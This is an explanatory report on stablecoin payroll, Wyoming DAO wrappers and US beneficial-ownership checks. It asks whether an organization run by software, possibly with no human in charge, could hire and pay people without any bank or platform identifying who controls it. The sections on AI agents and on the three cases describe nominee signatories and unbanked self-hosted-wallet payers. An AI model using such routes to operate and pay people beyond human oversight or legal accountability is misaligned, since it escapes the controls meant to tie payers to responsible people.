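# Cryptocurrency payroll and DAO legal entities as a way around bank onboarding

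## What an employer needs from a bank, and what crypto changes

Cryptocurrency payroll means paying workers in digital tokens instead of by bank transfer. The tokens are usually stablecoins, such as USDC or USDT, which are meant to hold the value of a currency, most often the US dollar. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that manages its funds and makes decisions at least partly through programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Wyoming allows a DAO to become a legal entity that can sign contracts. Together, the tokens and the legal entity appear to let a business run without a bank account, and therefore without bank onboarding, the checks a bank makes before it opens an account.

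Those checks require a business to name human beings, which is routine paperwork for most employers but may be impossible for an organization with no human in charge. The question is whether stablecoins and a DAO's legal entity would let such an organization hire people and pay them at scale without a bank learning who controls it.

### What the account does

An imaginary software firm, a Delaware limited liability company (LLC), pays 50 people abroad $3,000 each a month. One founder owns 60 percent, another owns 30 percent, and a few early employees share the last 10. Customers pay their invoices into the firm's bank account. On payday the bank sends $150,000 from that account to the 50 people's accounts, most of them at foreign banks. The firm also pays its taxes from its account, and accountants and tax inspectors can see from the statements what came in and who was paid.

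The account also ties the firm to named people, which the US government made a deliberate purpose of the system only fairly recently. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes the anti-money-laundering rules for banks, explained why in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016). Until then, banks had no duty to know which individuals owned or controlled their company customers, so criminals and kleptocrats could use the financial system anonymously behind a company's name. FinCEN expected that requiring banks to collect this information would help with investigations, sanctions enforcement and tax collection.

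### Bank onboarding, step by step

Financial firms must establish and verify who their customers are, through what are generally called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a US bank to obtain a company's name, a physical location such as its principal place of business, and normally a taxpayer identification number before opening an account. The bank then verifies that the company exists, for instance from certified articles of incorporation or a business license, or by checking public databases and references at other banks. If doubt remains, the bank's procedures must cover when to check the individuals with authority over the account, including signatories.

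The bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. It needs procedures for when it cannot, which cover refusing the account, restricting it while checks continue, closing it, and reporting suspicious activity to the government. The bank also compares the customer with federal lists of known or suspected terrorists.

The bank next looks at the beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control a legal entity. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* sets two tests for identifying them, one for ownership and one for control. The ownership test covers every individual who directly or indirectly holds 25 percent or more of the equity, so at most four people can meet it, and there may be none. In the software firm, both founders meet the ownership test, but the early employees do not.

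Shares held through another company still count toward a person's ownership. FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, reissued in May 2026, give the example of Betty, who holds 20 percent of a customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another. Her stakes total 36⅔ percent, so the bank must identify her. Carl, who holds 16⅔ percent through a single company, falls below the 25 percent threshold. If a trust holds 25 percent or more, the trustee counts as the owner.

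The control test requires one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the firm, such as a chief executive, managing member or treasurer. One of the founders can fill this role, in which case the bank collects two names instead of three. FinCEN states that when nobody owns 25 percent, the bank must still collect the details of one person who meets the control test. A nonprofit corporation or similar entity that has filed its papers with the state faces only the control test, so it must name someone even if it has no shareholders. The rule excludes listed companies, banks, state-regulated insurers and various other bodies, most of which already answer to a regulator. A new private company will rarely fit one of those exclusions.

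For each of these people, the bank collects a name, date of birth, address and government identification number, which for a foreigner can be a passport number. It must verify each person's identity, but may use a photocopy of the identity document to do so. The individual opening the account supplies the information, on the standard form or another way, and certifies that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The bank may rely on what the customer says about the ownership structure, without investigating it, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the answer.

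FinCEN requires the customer to name its ultimate owners, not "nominees" or "straw men". The control person should be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organization is run and has access to information about its daily operations. But the bank relies on the customer's honesty to enforce these rules when it opens an account, because it can confirm that the named person exists much more easily than it can confirm that the person runs the firm.

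Later monitoring makes up for some of that weakness. The bank must understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, use that to build a risk profile, and watch for transactions that do not fit. If the software firm told its bank it would pay 50 programmers and then began sending money to 5,000 strangers, the bank would have grounds to ask again who was in charge.

### The rules in December 2026

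The 2016 rule still applies, but in February 2026 FinCEN excused banks from repeating the owner checks each time an existing customer opens another account. A bank must still make them when a customer opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that undermine the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures require it. On November 17 FinCEN proposed writing that relief into the rule. According to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask for information on immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors warrant it, and would stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. None of these changes would remove the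 requirement to name a control person.

A separate duty with a very similar name has just ended for American companies, which may have given readers of the news the opposite impression. The Corporate Transparency Act, enacted in January 2021, required companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN, whether or not they had a bank account. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of entities, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). A final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 permanently exempted companies formed in the United States. Certain foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, but only their non-US owners. FinCEN also said it would delete what US persons had already submitted.

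Banks must still identify the owners of their business customers, even though domestic companies no longer have to report their owners to the federal registry. Three months after closing the registry to domestic companies, FinCEN was amending the bank rule and had not proposed repealing it. If anything, the bank's file now matters more, because an investigator can no longer look up the owners of the Delaware software firm in the federal database built for that purpose. A business that never approaches a bank leaves no such file.

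### What crypto puts in the bank's place

Suppose the software firm gives up its bank account and its customers agree to pay in USDC. The firm keeps the tokens in a self-hosted wallet, which regulators also call "unhosted". This is a crypto account controlled by whoever holds its secret key, with no company in between. On payday the key holder signs 50 transfers, and the network moves 3,000 tokens to each worker's wallet. Nobody has asked for a passport, because the firm didn't open an account with any institution. The beneficial-owner rule doesn't cover wallet software, since it applies only to banks, credit unions, mutual funds, and brokers and merchants in securities and commodities.

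The firm could go further and automate payroll with a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves tokens. It might release 3,000 tokens to each of 50 addresses on the first of every month. If the members also vote on pay and hiring through smart contracts that carry out the results, the firm has become a DAO. It may then struggle to sign a lease or an employment contract in its own name. The usual remedy is a legal wrapper, meaning a company, association or foundation that the members form so that the DAO can contract, own property and be sued as one legal person. Wyoming offers two wrappers designed for DAOs: the DAO LLC, created in 2021, and the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), which needs at least 100 members.

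Crypto payroll still depends on intermediaries. Every stablecoin of this kind has an issuer, the company that creates it, holds its reserves and redeems it for ordinary money. A worker who must pay rent in pesos also needs an off-ramp, which is any service or person that exchanges crypto for ordinary money. Many off-ramps are crypto service providers, regulated businesses such as exchanges and custodians that handle crypto for customers and run their own identity checks. The firm usually needs an off-ramp too when it pays its taxes, because governments generally require payment in their own currency.

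The stablecoin market is large enough to make the arrangement practical. In its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, counted more than 250 stablecoins by mid-2025, with a total value above $300 billion. FATF is concerned about transfers like the payday one above, which pass directly between self-hosted wallets with no regulated firm involved. It also cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that stablecoins made up 84 percent of illicit crypto transaction volume in 2025. That estimate doesn't show what share of stablecoin payments are criminal or how many are wages. FATF recommends, among other controls, giving issuers the power to freeze tokens already in circulation and requiring customer checks when someone redeems them.

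### Why writers on AI raise the question

Software can store a secret key as well as a person can, because the key is just a number, but it cannot show a passport. *The Agent Economy* (2026) bases its case for blockchain-based AI agents on this difference. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. People use state-issued birth certificates and social security numbers to open accounts, own property and make contracts. An agent has no legal status of its own, and it cannot use ordinary financial services unless a legal entity sponsors it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), a paper about the harms such access might cause, notes that commentators have called agents' inability to hold and spend money a "huge limiting factor".

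Crypto is only one way around that limit. The same paper points to conventional payment products that let an agent buy things on a consumer's behalf through existing card networks or bank accounts. The agent spends from an account that someone with a passport has already opened. An AI system would therefore need crypto only to pay people from an account with no identified person behind it.

A wallet may change less than its promoters suggest. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) separates automation from autonomy: a wallet lets an agent transact without a human approving each payment, but whoever operates the model or its servers can still switch the agent off. An operator with that power looks much like a human in charge. The survey does identify one advantage of blockchains: they can ensure that a payment is treated the same whether a person or a program sent it.

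A harder problem is identifying who is legally responsible for the payer. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), when an LLC asks for credit, a bank looks it up in the state registry, identifies its registered agent and managing members, and contacts them to confirm that the person asking has authority. The paper argues that banks cannot apply this procedure directly to AI agents. It proposes a public registry that would let a bank check a credential signed with the agent's private key and trace the agent's ownership, but acknowledges that the infrastructure does not yet exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorization to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The software firm's 50 workers would be in a similar position if they knew their employer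 only by a wallet address. Each transfer would prove that the sender had the key, but the workers would not know whom to sue if the transfers stopped.

### Three cases

"An AI that employs people without a bank" can describe three quite different organizations, and an argument that settles the question for one may not apply to the others. They differ in whether they have a human principal (a natural person on whose behalf the organization acts and who can direct it or answer for it) and in whether they intend to obey the law.

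The most demanding case is an employer that has valid contracts, pays wages in a form the law accepts, and pays its taxes, but has no natural person directing it or answering for it. It fails a bank's control test because it can't truthfully name a person who controls it. Crypto might let it do without a bank, but it would still need a legal form, and *The Agent Economy* concedes that agents inside shell companies or trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

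An organization with a human in charge in name only would look from outside like any other small company. A person signs the formation papers and is listed on the bank's form as managing member, but software decides whom to hire and what to pay them. This organization may not need crypto, because the signatory can show the bank a passport. But FinCEN describes a control person as someone responsible for how the organization is run, so a signatory without that responsibility does not qualify, and the bank has opened the account on a false statement. The rule contains no test for when a founder stops running the firm. A founder who reads the software's proposals and sometimes refuses them is still running it, but one who has approved every proposal unread for a year probably is not.

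A payer that ignores the law needs neither a legal entity nor a bank. It can hold tokens in a self-hosted wallet and send them to people willing to work for them, without registering as an employer, withholding tax or screening anyone against a sanctions list. A human may or may not be behind it. These payments can be illegal and still possible, so the obstacles that matter are practical. People have to be willing to work for a payer they may never be able to sue, an issuer may freeze the tokens, and workers still need local currency to pay their rent.

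## How a stablecoin payroll works

A larger employer than the software firm might have 1,000 contractors in several countries who each earn $1,500 a month, for a monthly payroll of $1.5 million. It can pay them in stablecoins through a payroll platform, a company that collects the money, converts it and passes it on, or it can send tokens directly from its own wallet to theirs. Both methods may use the same tokens and networks, but a platform asks the employer to identify itself.

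### Getting the tokens

An employer that earns dollars has to buy its stablecoins, which it can do from the issuer. According to Circle's *How minting and redemption works*, a business buys USDC by sending dollars to its Circle account, and Circle creates ("mints") one token for each dollar. The business can redeem tokens for dollars at the same rate. Eco, which sells stablecoin transfer services, says the bank wire costs about $25 and minting is free. Circle takes two to eight weeks to review a new business customer.

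Eco advises DAOs without a legal wrapper to buy USDC from exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken, or from trading desks that handle large amounts. Those sellers run identity checks too, and buyers usually pay them from a bank account.

An employer whose customers pay in stablecoins can skip buying them, but such customers are rare. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* (2026), a study with the data firm Artemis Analytics, estimated that businesses paid each other about $226 billion in stablecoins in 2025. That was more than eight times the 2024 figure, but still only about 0.01 percent of all payments between businesses. An employer could in principle fund the example payroll of $18 million a year from this market, if it sells something that the few firms paying in stablecoins want.

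An employer without a bank can also use an account with another kind of financial company. Stripe's *Stablecoins in Treasury* describes an account in which a business can receive, hold, convert and send stablecoins, even in markets where Stripe, a large payments company, offers no balance in ordinary currency.

### Paying 1,000 wallets

Each worker gives the employer a wallet address. The employer will probably bundle the 1,000 transfers into batches instead of signing each one separately. In *Bulk Withdrawal ERC20 Tokens*, BitGo, which holds crypto for institutions, explains how this works for its customers. For each batch, the blockchain records a single call to a smart contract, and every recipient gets tokens directly from the employer's wallet. BitGo gives a typical limit of about 100 recipients per batch. Circle recommends no more than 500 for its contract template, because a larger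 batch can raise the network fee sharply or fail. The example payroll therefore needs between two and ten batches.

A DAO often keeps its money in a shared wallet, which releases funds only after a set number of key holders have signed. Kaia's *Use CSV Airdrop* shows how these key holders can pay many people on the Kaia blockchain. One of them uploads a list of addresses and amounts, and the group submits the whole list as one transaction.

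A smart contract can run the payroll, but on Ethereum and similar networks it cannot start itself. An account has to send a transaction to trigger each payday's payments and pay the fee, although a program on a timer can do this. The list of payees also changes as people join and leave, and whoever can edit it controls the payroll, even if the payments are automated.

The transfer settles within seconds or minutes, at any hour of any day. The worker receives 1,500 tokens without a payslip, invoice or tax form, and the employer cannot recall a payment sent to the wrong address. The payment is also visible to anyone who knows which wallets belong to whom. Stablecoin Insider's *Who Is Adding Stablecoins to Payroll and Why It's No Longer Optional*, an article that promotes the platform Rise, quotes Ken O'Friel, who runs the payroll company Toku, as saying that finance chiefs at public companies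 are keen on stablecoins "until they realize their payroll would be public". In January 2026 Toku and two partners introduced a payroll system that uses cryptography to hide the amounts.

### Paying through a platform

Deel, a payroll company with about 1.5 million workers on its system, introduced its own stablecoin, DLUSD, in June 2026. Stripe supplies the technology and describes the pay cycle as follows. Stripe collects the employer's dollars by direct debit and screens the payment for fraud, and its subsidiary Bridge converts the dollars into DLUSD. The tokens go to the contractor's Deel balance, held in a wallet that another Stripe subsidiary, Privy, has built into the Deel app. The whole transaction runs on the Tempo blockchain. The contractor sees a dollar balance and can spend it with a card. The employer handles no tokens, but it needs a bank account for the direct debit.

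Remote, a competitor, has contractors use their own wallets. According to Remote's *How can contractors receive stablecoin payouts?*, the option is available to contractors whose clients pay Remote in US dollars. The contractor opens a Stripe account, links a wallet to it and receives USDC there. The platform's balance stays in ordinary money until Stripe converts it for the payout, according to Stripe's *Stablecoin payouts for Connect*. Stripe offers the service only to US platforms, and it pays only individuals and sole proprietors in certain countries, which do not include India or Nigeria. Companies and nonprofits cannot receive these payouts, so a DAO with a legal wrapper could not be paid this way for its work.

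Rise has handled stablecoins since it launched in 2022. Stablecoin Insider reports that employers can deposit dollars or stablecoins, and that each worker can choose local currency or crypto every pay cycle. Deel's employers have been able to fund payroll from a stablecoin treasury since January 2026, according to Deel's *Your Team Can Get Paid Their Way*. An employer with tokens but no bank account could therefore pay its 1,000 contractors through Deel or Rise, if the platform accepted it as a customer.

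### Who identifies the employer

Remote starts a "know your business" (KYB) check, the corporate version of KYC, as soon as a company invites its first worker. Nneka explains in *KYB review*, a Remote help page, that the company can keep entering workers' details during the check but cannot pay anyone until Remote approves the company. Approval usually takes no more than 24 hours once Remote has all the information.

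A person has to complete the review. According to Olamolu's *How to complete business verification (KYB) for Remote Payment Services*, this must be a legal representative of the company or an administrator with a letter of authorization. An employer with several legal entities must repeat the process for each. For the UK and the EU, Remote's *Business Verification Process (KYB)* lists what that person should have ready, including a government-issued photo ID, the names and birth dates of all directors, and details of all ultimate beneficial owners. Remote's requirement on directors goes further than the US bank rule, which requires information on only one person in control.

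Deel runs KYC checks on every customer and screens every transaction and payee against sanctions lists. It also checks that a business's industry and country are on its lists of accepted ones, which are approved by outside lawyers and by Deel's banking and payment partners. A bank can therefore have some influence over whether Deel accepts an employer, even if the bank has never dealt with that employer.

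Stripe checks both the workers and the businesses for Remote's stablecoin payouts. Nikos Theodorou, Remote's vice president for payments, says in Stripe's *Remote helps contractors save over 1% of payout value* that the arrangement is attractive because it separates these payments from those Remote makes through its other banking partners. No crypto passes through Remote's bank accounts.

The platforms that started in crypto make similar checks. According to Mercury, a financial technology company that features Rise in its customer stories, Rise gives users and organizations a digital identity, in the form of a smart contract, only after they complete KYC. Bitwage, which has run crypto payroll since 2014, may ask an employer for its formation papers and for information about its beneficial owners and directors. It accepts a bank statement, among other documents, as proof of the company's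 address.

| How the employer pays | Who identifies the employer, and when | Who identifies the worker, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Its bank, before opening the account | The worker's bank, before opening the account |
| Platform, from dollars | Its bank, then the platform or its payment partner before the first payday | The platform or its payment partner, before the first payout |
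| Platform, from stablecoins | The platform or its payment partner, before the first payday | The platform or its payment partner, before the first payout |
| Direct, with tokens it bought | Usually its bank, and the issuer or exchange, before the purchase | Nobody at payday; a regulated off-ramp, if the worker uses one |
| Direct, with tokens it earned | Nobody | Nobody at payday; a regulated off-ramp, if the worker uses one |

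An employer can pay its staff in stablecoins without a financial firm asking who runs it only if it earns the tokens and sends them from its own wallet. A regulated seller will ask when the employer buys tokens, and so will a payroll platform, even if the employer deposits stablecoins and has never had a bank account.

An employer that buys USDC from Circle could also pay workers directly from its Circle account. Circle notes that US rules require identity data about the sender for transfers of $3,000 or more. A $1,500 wage falls below that threshold, but the employer gains little privacy because Circle already has the company's details from the account review.

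Platform checks probably have the same weakness as bank checks, which confirm that the named people exist but not that they run the company. A company with a human in charge in name only might well pass Remote's review, but an organization with nobody to name could not complete the form.

### What 1,000 payments cost

Stablecoin payroll is usually compared with an international bank wire. *Why Stablecoins Are Replacing the SWIFT Wire*, an article by Yin on Deel's website, lists the charges for a wire: $25 to $50 to send the money, $15 to $35 for each intermediary bank, $10 to $20 to receive it, and 2 to 5 percent lost in the exchange rate. With one intermediary, a $1,500 payment costs $80 to $180. It takes three to five business days. Paying 1,000 workers this way costs $80,000 to $180,000, or about 5 to 12 percent of the payroll. Yin's overall range is lower, at 3 to 8 percent, which better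 fits the $3,000 salary in the article because fixed fees are twice as large a share of a $1,500 payment.

Few employers would send 1,000 separate wires every month, however. Most would look for a service that pays workers by local transfer in each country, and stablecoins have a smaller advantage over that kind of service. Theodorou estimates that contractors who take USDC get their money two to three days sooner than through Remote's other payout methods and avoid exchange costs of a little more than 1 percent, which is about $15 on a $1,500 wage.

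An employer that uses a platform pays for the service as well as the transfers. If the platform charges $49 per contractor a month and adds nothing for conversion, the example payroll costs $49,000 to run, or 3.3 percent of its value. Besides making payments, Rise, for instance, handles identity checks and tax forms, according to Stablecoin Insider. Deel charges employees nothing to take part of their net salary in stablecoins and bills the employer $10 a month for each one who does.

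Deel can also earn money on what workers leave in their accounts. According to *Behind Deel's Plan to Turn $22B of Payroll Flow Into Stablecoin Float*, a financial technology newsletter, the reserves behind DLUSD sit in short-term assets such as Treasury bills, which yield roughly 3.6 percent, and Deel keeps the yield after a small fee to Bridge. A balance of $1,500 left in DLUSD for a year would bring in about $54, before any rewards Deel pays on it.

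Eco's *Cheapest Way to Send USDT* lists network fees for November 20, 2026 of less than one cent per transfer on most blockchains, about six cents on Ethereum, and $1.98 to $4.16 on Tron. At those rates, an employer that pays directly would spend less than $10 on a thousand separate transfers on most networks, about $60 on Ethereum, and up to $4,160 on Tron. Fees vary over time. Six weeks earlier, Eco put an Ethereum transfer at $0.22. Eco's figures are for USDT, but sending USDC over the same network takes a similar amount of computation.

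Workers who need local currency then pay a fee to an off-ramp, a service that exchanges stablecoins for ordinary money. *Stablecoin Payroll*, published by Spark, a company that builds stablecoin technology on Bitcoin, puts the fee at 0.1 to 2 percent, or $1.50 to $30 on a $1,500 wage. If all 1,000 workers convert their full wages, they pay $1,500 to $30,000 in total.

| Monthly payroll of $1.5 million | 1,000 bank wires | Platform at an assumed $49 per worker, paying out in stablecoins | Direct from the employer's wallet |
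|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer and service fees | $50,000–105,000 | About $49,000 | Under $100 on Ethereum or a cheaper network, including the wire to buy USDC |
| Conversion to local money | $30,000–75,000 | $1,500–30,000 | $1,500–30,000 |
| Total | $80,000–180,000 | About $50,500–79,000 | About $1,500–30,000 |
| Time to reach the worker | 3–5 business days | Minutes, once the employer's deposit has arrived | Minutes, once the tokens are in the employer's wallet |

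The platform fee is assumed, nearly all the other prices come from companies that sell stablecoin services, and the wire column shows the most expensive way to use a bank. Even so, sending the tokens costs almost nothing on most networks, so the platform fee would mainly cover administration. An employer that pays directly must draft contracts and keep tax records itself. A business run by software might do that work cheaply, which would give it a financial reason to avoid platforms even if it had nothing to hide.

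The times in the table exclude preparation. The employer first goes through a one-time review, which typically takes a day at Remote and can take two months at Circle. Each month, the employer also has to send dollars from its bank to the platform or issuer, so a payroll that starts in a bank still depends partly on banking hours.

### How many people are already paid this way

The most widely repeated figure on crypto pay comes from a survey, now two years old, by Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto companies. It found that the share of people in the crypto industry who took their pay in crypto rose from about 3 percent in 2023 to 9.6 percent in 2024. Blockworks' *Stablecoins accounted for 90% of salaries paid in crypto in 2024* puts the sample at around 1,600 people, drawn from crypto startups and the wider crypto community. Spark repeats the two percentages as the growth of "individual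 crypto salary uptake" without mentioning that everyone in the survey worked in crypto.

Pantera also found that USDC made up 63 percent of crypto salaries and USDT 28.6 percent. It attributed the gap to the big payroll companies, none of which offered USDT at the time. Deel has since added USDT payouts, in August, according to Bramwell (2026) in *Deel Enables Stablecoin Payouts to Plasma One*. Many workers prefer USDT when they can choose. On Rise, which offers both, workers in India withdrew $30.5 million in USDT and $6.4 million in USDC. The choice of stablecoin also determines which issuer can freeze a worker's tokens.

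Stripe surveyed more than 2,300 gig workers, contractors, creators, freelancers and marketplace sellers in 20 countries for a report it published in 2026. Kulkarni and Martins-Collum, in *Why global workers are driving demand for stablecoin payouts*, report that 57 percent would accept stablecoins if platforms offered them, and that 18 percent of those in emerging markets already received them. Stripe sells such payouts, and workers who say yes in a survey commit to nothing. Better evidence may come from a Stripe pilot in which 90 percent of independent workers chose to use Link, Stripe's wallet, rather than set up their own. If that preference is general, most workers will end up with a wallet from a company that knows who they are, even when their employer would pay an anonymous address.

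Reported use was far higher in another survey, but YouGov conducted it for BVNK, which sells stablecoin payment services, and included only people who had held cryptocurrency in the past year or intended to buy some. InvestmentNews' *Stablecoins move from crypto curiosity to everyday currency, global survey shows* (2026) reports that 39 percent of the 4,658 adults surveyed in 15 countries for BVNK's *Stablecoin Utility Report 2026* (2026) said they received some income in stablecoins. On average, those people received about 35 percent of their annual earnings that way, which suggests that even people who receive stablecoins get most of their income in other forms.

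Payment volumes are a better measure of use than surveys, and they are small. Deel said in May 2026 that it paid 10,000 contractors in stablecoins, fewer than 1 percent of the workers on its system. Spark puts Deel's 2025 crypto payouts at $250 million, about 1 percent of its $22 billion total payroll. Toku reports about $1 billion a year, but that includes companies' own tokens as well as stablecoins.

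McKinsey, a source outside the payroll industry, counted $390 billion in real stablecoin payments for 2025. About $90 billion of that was payroll and remittances, less than 0.1 percent of all such payments worldwide. Most of the $90 billion was probably people sending money to one another, since McKinsey's *Stablecoins find their niche* gives only $11 billion for payments from businesses to consumers, the category where wages would normally fall. These totals are hard to reconcile with Spark's unsourced statement that a quarter of businesses worldwide had adopted crypto payroll by 2025.

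Payroll that reaches workers as stablecoins often begins in a bank. Bernardo Brites, who runs the payments company Trace Finance, argues in PYMNTS's *Trace Finance CEO* (2026) that stablecoins may replace part of the system for moving money across borders but will not eliminate banks from it. The best evidence on payroll comes from Rise, which publishes the flows through its platform. From its launch to early 2026, employers deposited $969.8 million in ordinary money (about 72%) and $383.1 million in crypto (about 28%). Workers withdrew $793.9 million in ordinary money (about 60%) and $537.6 million in crypto (about 40%). Rise converted $154.5 million of employers' ordinary money into tokens to cover the difference.

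Rise attracts employers who already want to use crypto, so the share of deposits that come from banks is probably higher at other payroll companies. Rise's figures also understate the role of banks, because an employer that deposits USDC may have bought it with dollars from a bank account. Only about 12 percent of US employers' deposits were in USDC. Employers in the United Arab Emirates supplied nearly half of the crypto deposited, and those in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands deposited more crypto than ordinary money.

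Rise's deposit figures show little sign that employers are moving away from banks as the platform grows. Crypto made up about 27 percent of the deposits Rise itemizes for the latest 12 months, compared with about 30 percent before that. But the itemized deposits fall $90 million short of the total Rise states for the same year, and if most of the difference was crypto, crypto's share rose.

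## Whether wages may be paid in tokens

The law may not count tokens as wages even after they reach a worker's wallet, in which case the employer may still owe the money. Whether tokens count depends mostly on where the worker lives and whether the worker is an employee or an independent contractor.

### The US rule on the form of wages

The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), the federal law on minimum wage and overtime, requires employers to pay both in "cash or negotiable instrument payable at par". A check is the usual example of such an instrument, because the holder can exchange it for its full face value in money. J. J. Keller's *Payment in cash or its equivalent required* (2026) reproduces the regulation, which lets employers count the reasonable cost of board and lodging toward the wage but makes no such exception for digital tokens.

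The Labor Department's public affairs office said in April 2022 that "cash" in this rule has long meant only money backed by a government, as Raza reports in *Gambling with FLSA Liability*. But a press statement is not a regulation, and some lawyers treat the question as open. The department lets employers pay in a foreign currency if the wages are worth enough in dollars at the exchange rate on payday. Proskauer's *Can We Pay Our Employees in Cryptocurrency?* (2022) says it is unclear whether the department or the courts would treat crypto the same way.

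A stablecoin has a better claim than bitcoin to count as cash because its issuer redeems it at face value. But a worker without an account at the issuer usually has to sell the tokens to an exchange or another person at whatever price they offer, whereas a check entitles the worker to the full sum. Employers who pay in stablecoins therefore risk a court counting that difference against them.

The federal rule covers only the pay the FLSA requires. Proskauer takes this to mean that an employer may pay amounts above the minimum wage and overtime in crypto. PayrollOrg, a body for payroll professionals, is more cautious. It counts ordinary salary as part of the base wages that employers must pay in government currency, and says crypto may be allowed for amounts beyond what the law requires, particularly optional bonuses.

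Paying in tokens can also distract from whether the pay is high enough. Raza describes Decentral Games, which hired people in 2021 to greet players in a virtual casino and reportedly paid them $500 a month in tokens for four-hour daily shifts. At five days a week, that is about $5.77 an hour, below the federal minimum of $7.25. If the greeters were US employees, their pay would have been too low even if it had been in cash.

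State laws are often stricter, and the federal rules leave them in force. Fisher Phillips' *Cryptocurrency Clamor* lists ten states that require wages in US currency, including California, Texas, Illinois and Delaware, though the details and exemptions vary. National Law Review's *Cryptocurrency As Compensation* gives Pennsylvania's wording as "lawful money of the United States or check". Such a law can apply to the whole wage, unlike the federal rule. California lets employers pay with an instrument only if the worker can cash it on demand, without discount, at an established place of business in the state. A worker with USDC in a self-hosted wallet would struggle to find a business that cashes it on those terms.

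### What the stablecoin law changed

In July 2025 the United States adopted its first federal law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act. Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Stablecoin* (2026) describes issuers' main duties under the act, which include holding safe reserves such as Treasury bills, disclosing how holders can redeem tokens, and reporting regularly on the reserves. These duties should make a stablecoin's dollar value more dependable, but the act did not amend the FLSA, and the wage regulation still had its old wording in May 2026. The U.S. Department of Labor relaunched its opinion letter program in June 2025, so employers can ask how an unclear rule applies to them. The department has apparently not yet issued a letter on crypto wages.

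State legislators have proposed more direct changes, but for state employees. MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5670* (2026) summarizes a bill that would let Michigan's civil servants choose among cash, direct deposit and at least six digital currencies from January 2027. Its sponsor introduced it in March 2026, and the House referred it to a committee. According to Bitcoin Magazine, an Oklahoma bill would let state employees take their pay in bitcoin, dollars or both, and change their choice each pay period. Under both bills the employee chooses the currency, so neither would let an employer without a bank account decide to pay only in tokens.

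### One paycheck

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats stablecoins as property, not money. According to Wood in *Stablecoin Payroll Gains Momentum, but IRS Rules Pose Compliance Challenges*, the employer must therefore work out the tokens' market value in dollars when it transfers them, withhold income and payroll taxes as it would from cash wages, and report the value on the employee's annual W-2 form. The employee must also report later transactions with the tokens, because spending or selling them is a disposal of property.

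For example, an employee earns $25 an hour in a state with no income tax and no wage rules of its own. In two weeks, the employee works 80 regular hours and 10 overtime hours at $37.50, for gross pay of $2,375. On Proskauer's reading, the employer must pay $955 of this in money, which covers the overtime ($375) and the federal minimum wage for the regular hours ($580). Taxes the employer withholds count toward the $955. The table assumes $200 in income tax withholding and leaves out unemployment taxes.

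| Part of the paycheck | Amount | Form and recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's Social Security and Medicare taxes (7.65%) | $181.69 | Dollars, to the IRS |
| Employee's income tax | $200.00 | Dollars, to the IRS |
| Remainder of the required $955 | $573.31 | Dollars, to the employee |
| Pay above the federal minimum | $1,420.00 | Tokens, if the employee agrees |
| Employer's matching Social Security and Medicare taxes | $181.69 | Dollars, to the IRS |

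The employer needs $1,136.69 in dollars for this paycheck, or 44 percent of what the employee costs it. If it ignored the cash rule and paid all the take-home wages in tokens, it would still owe the IRS $563.38. With 1,000 such employees, it would owe about $563,000 every two weeks.

The IRS collects payroll taxes electronically and in dollars, usually from the employer's bank account or through a payroll service. An employer that earns only tokens therefore has to sell some of them and send the proceeds through a company that will ask who runs the business. The employer also needs an employer identification number, and the IRS requires a private applicant to name an individual as the responsible party. An organization with no human in charge would have trouble with that application even if it had the dollars to pay its taxes.

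Stablecoins also occasionally lose value against the dollar, as USDC did briefly when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. If the employer in the example sent 1,993 tokens as take-home pay on a day when each was worth 90 cents, the employee would receive about $199 too little. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, warns that swings in value can push pay below the minimum wage in places that measure pay when the worker receives it, though the firm considers this mainly a problem with other kinds of crypto.

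Employers can avoid most of these problems by calculating and paying wages in dollars and letting employees convert them. New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, was paid this way in 2022 after promising to take three paychecks in crypto. According to Morrison Foerster's *Paying Employees in Cryptocurrency*, federal rules barred the city from paying in crypto, but anyone it paid in dollars could have an exchange convert the money before it reached their account. Deel likewise advises employers to meet the minimum wage in dollar terms and treat stablecoins as a supplement or a conversion. The method is legally safe because the payroll starts in dollars, which also makes it little use to an employer trying to do without a bank.

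### Why contractors get most of the crypto

Federal minimum wage and overtime rules protect employees, not independent contractors, who are in business for themselves. A client can generally pay a contractor in whatever form the two agree on, and normally doesn't withhold tax. Wood notes that a company must report the dollar value of a US contractor's crypto pay on a 1099-NEC form, and that in 2026 the threshold for certain such reports rose from $600 to $2,000 a year. This requirement usually doesn't apply to a contractor who works abroad and is not a US taxpayer.

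If the employee in the example became a genuine contractor, the client could send all $2,375 in USDC and owe the IRS nothing on payday. The contractor would be the one who needed dollars to pay the tax. This is probably much of the reason Remote offers stablecoin payouts to contractors and Deel counts its stablecoin users among contractors. Many contractors also work in other countries, where a bank transfer is slow or expensive.

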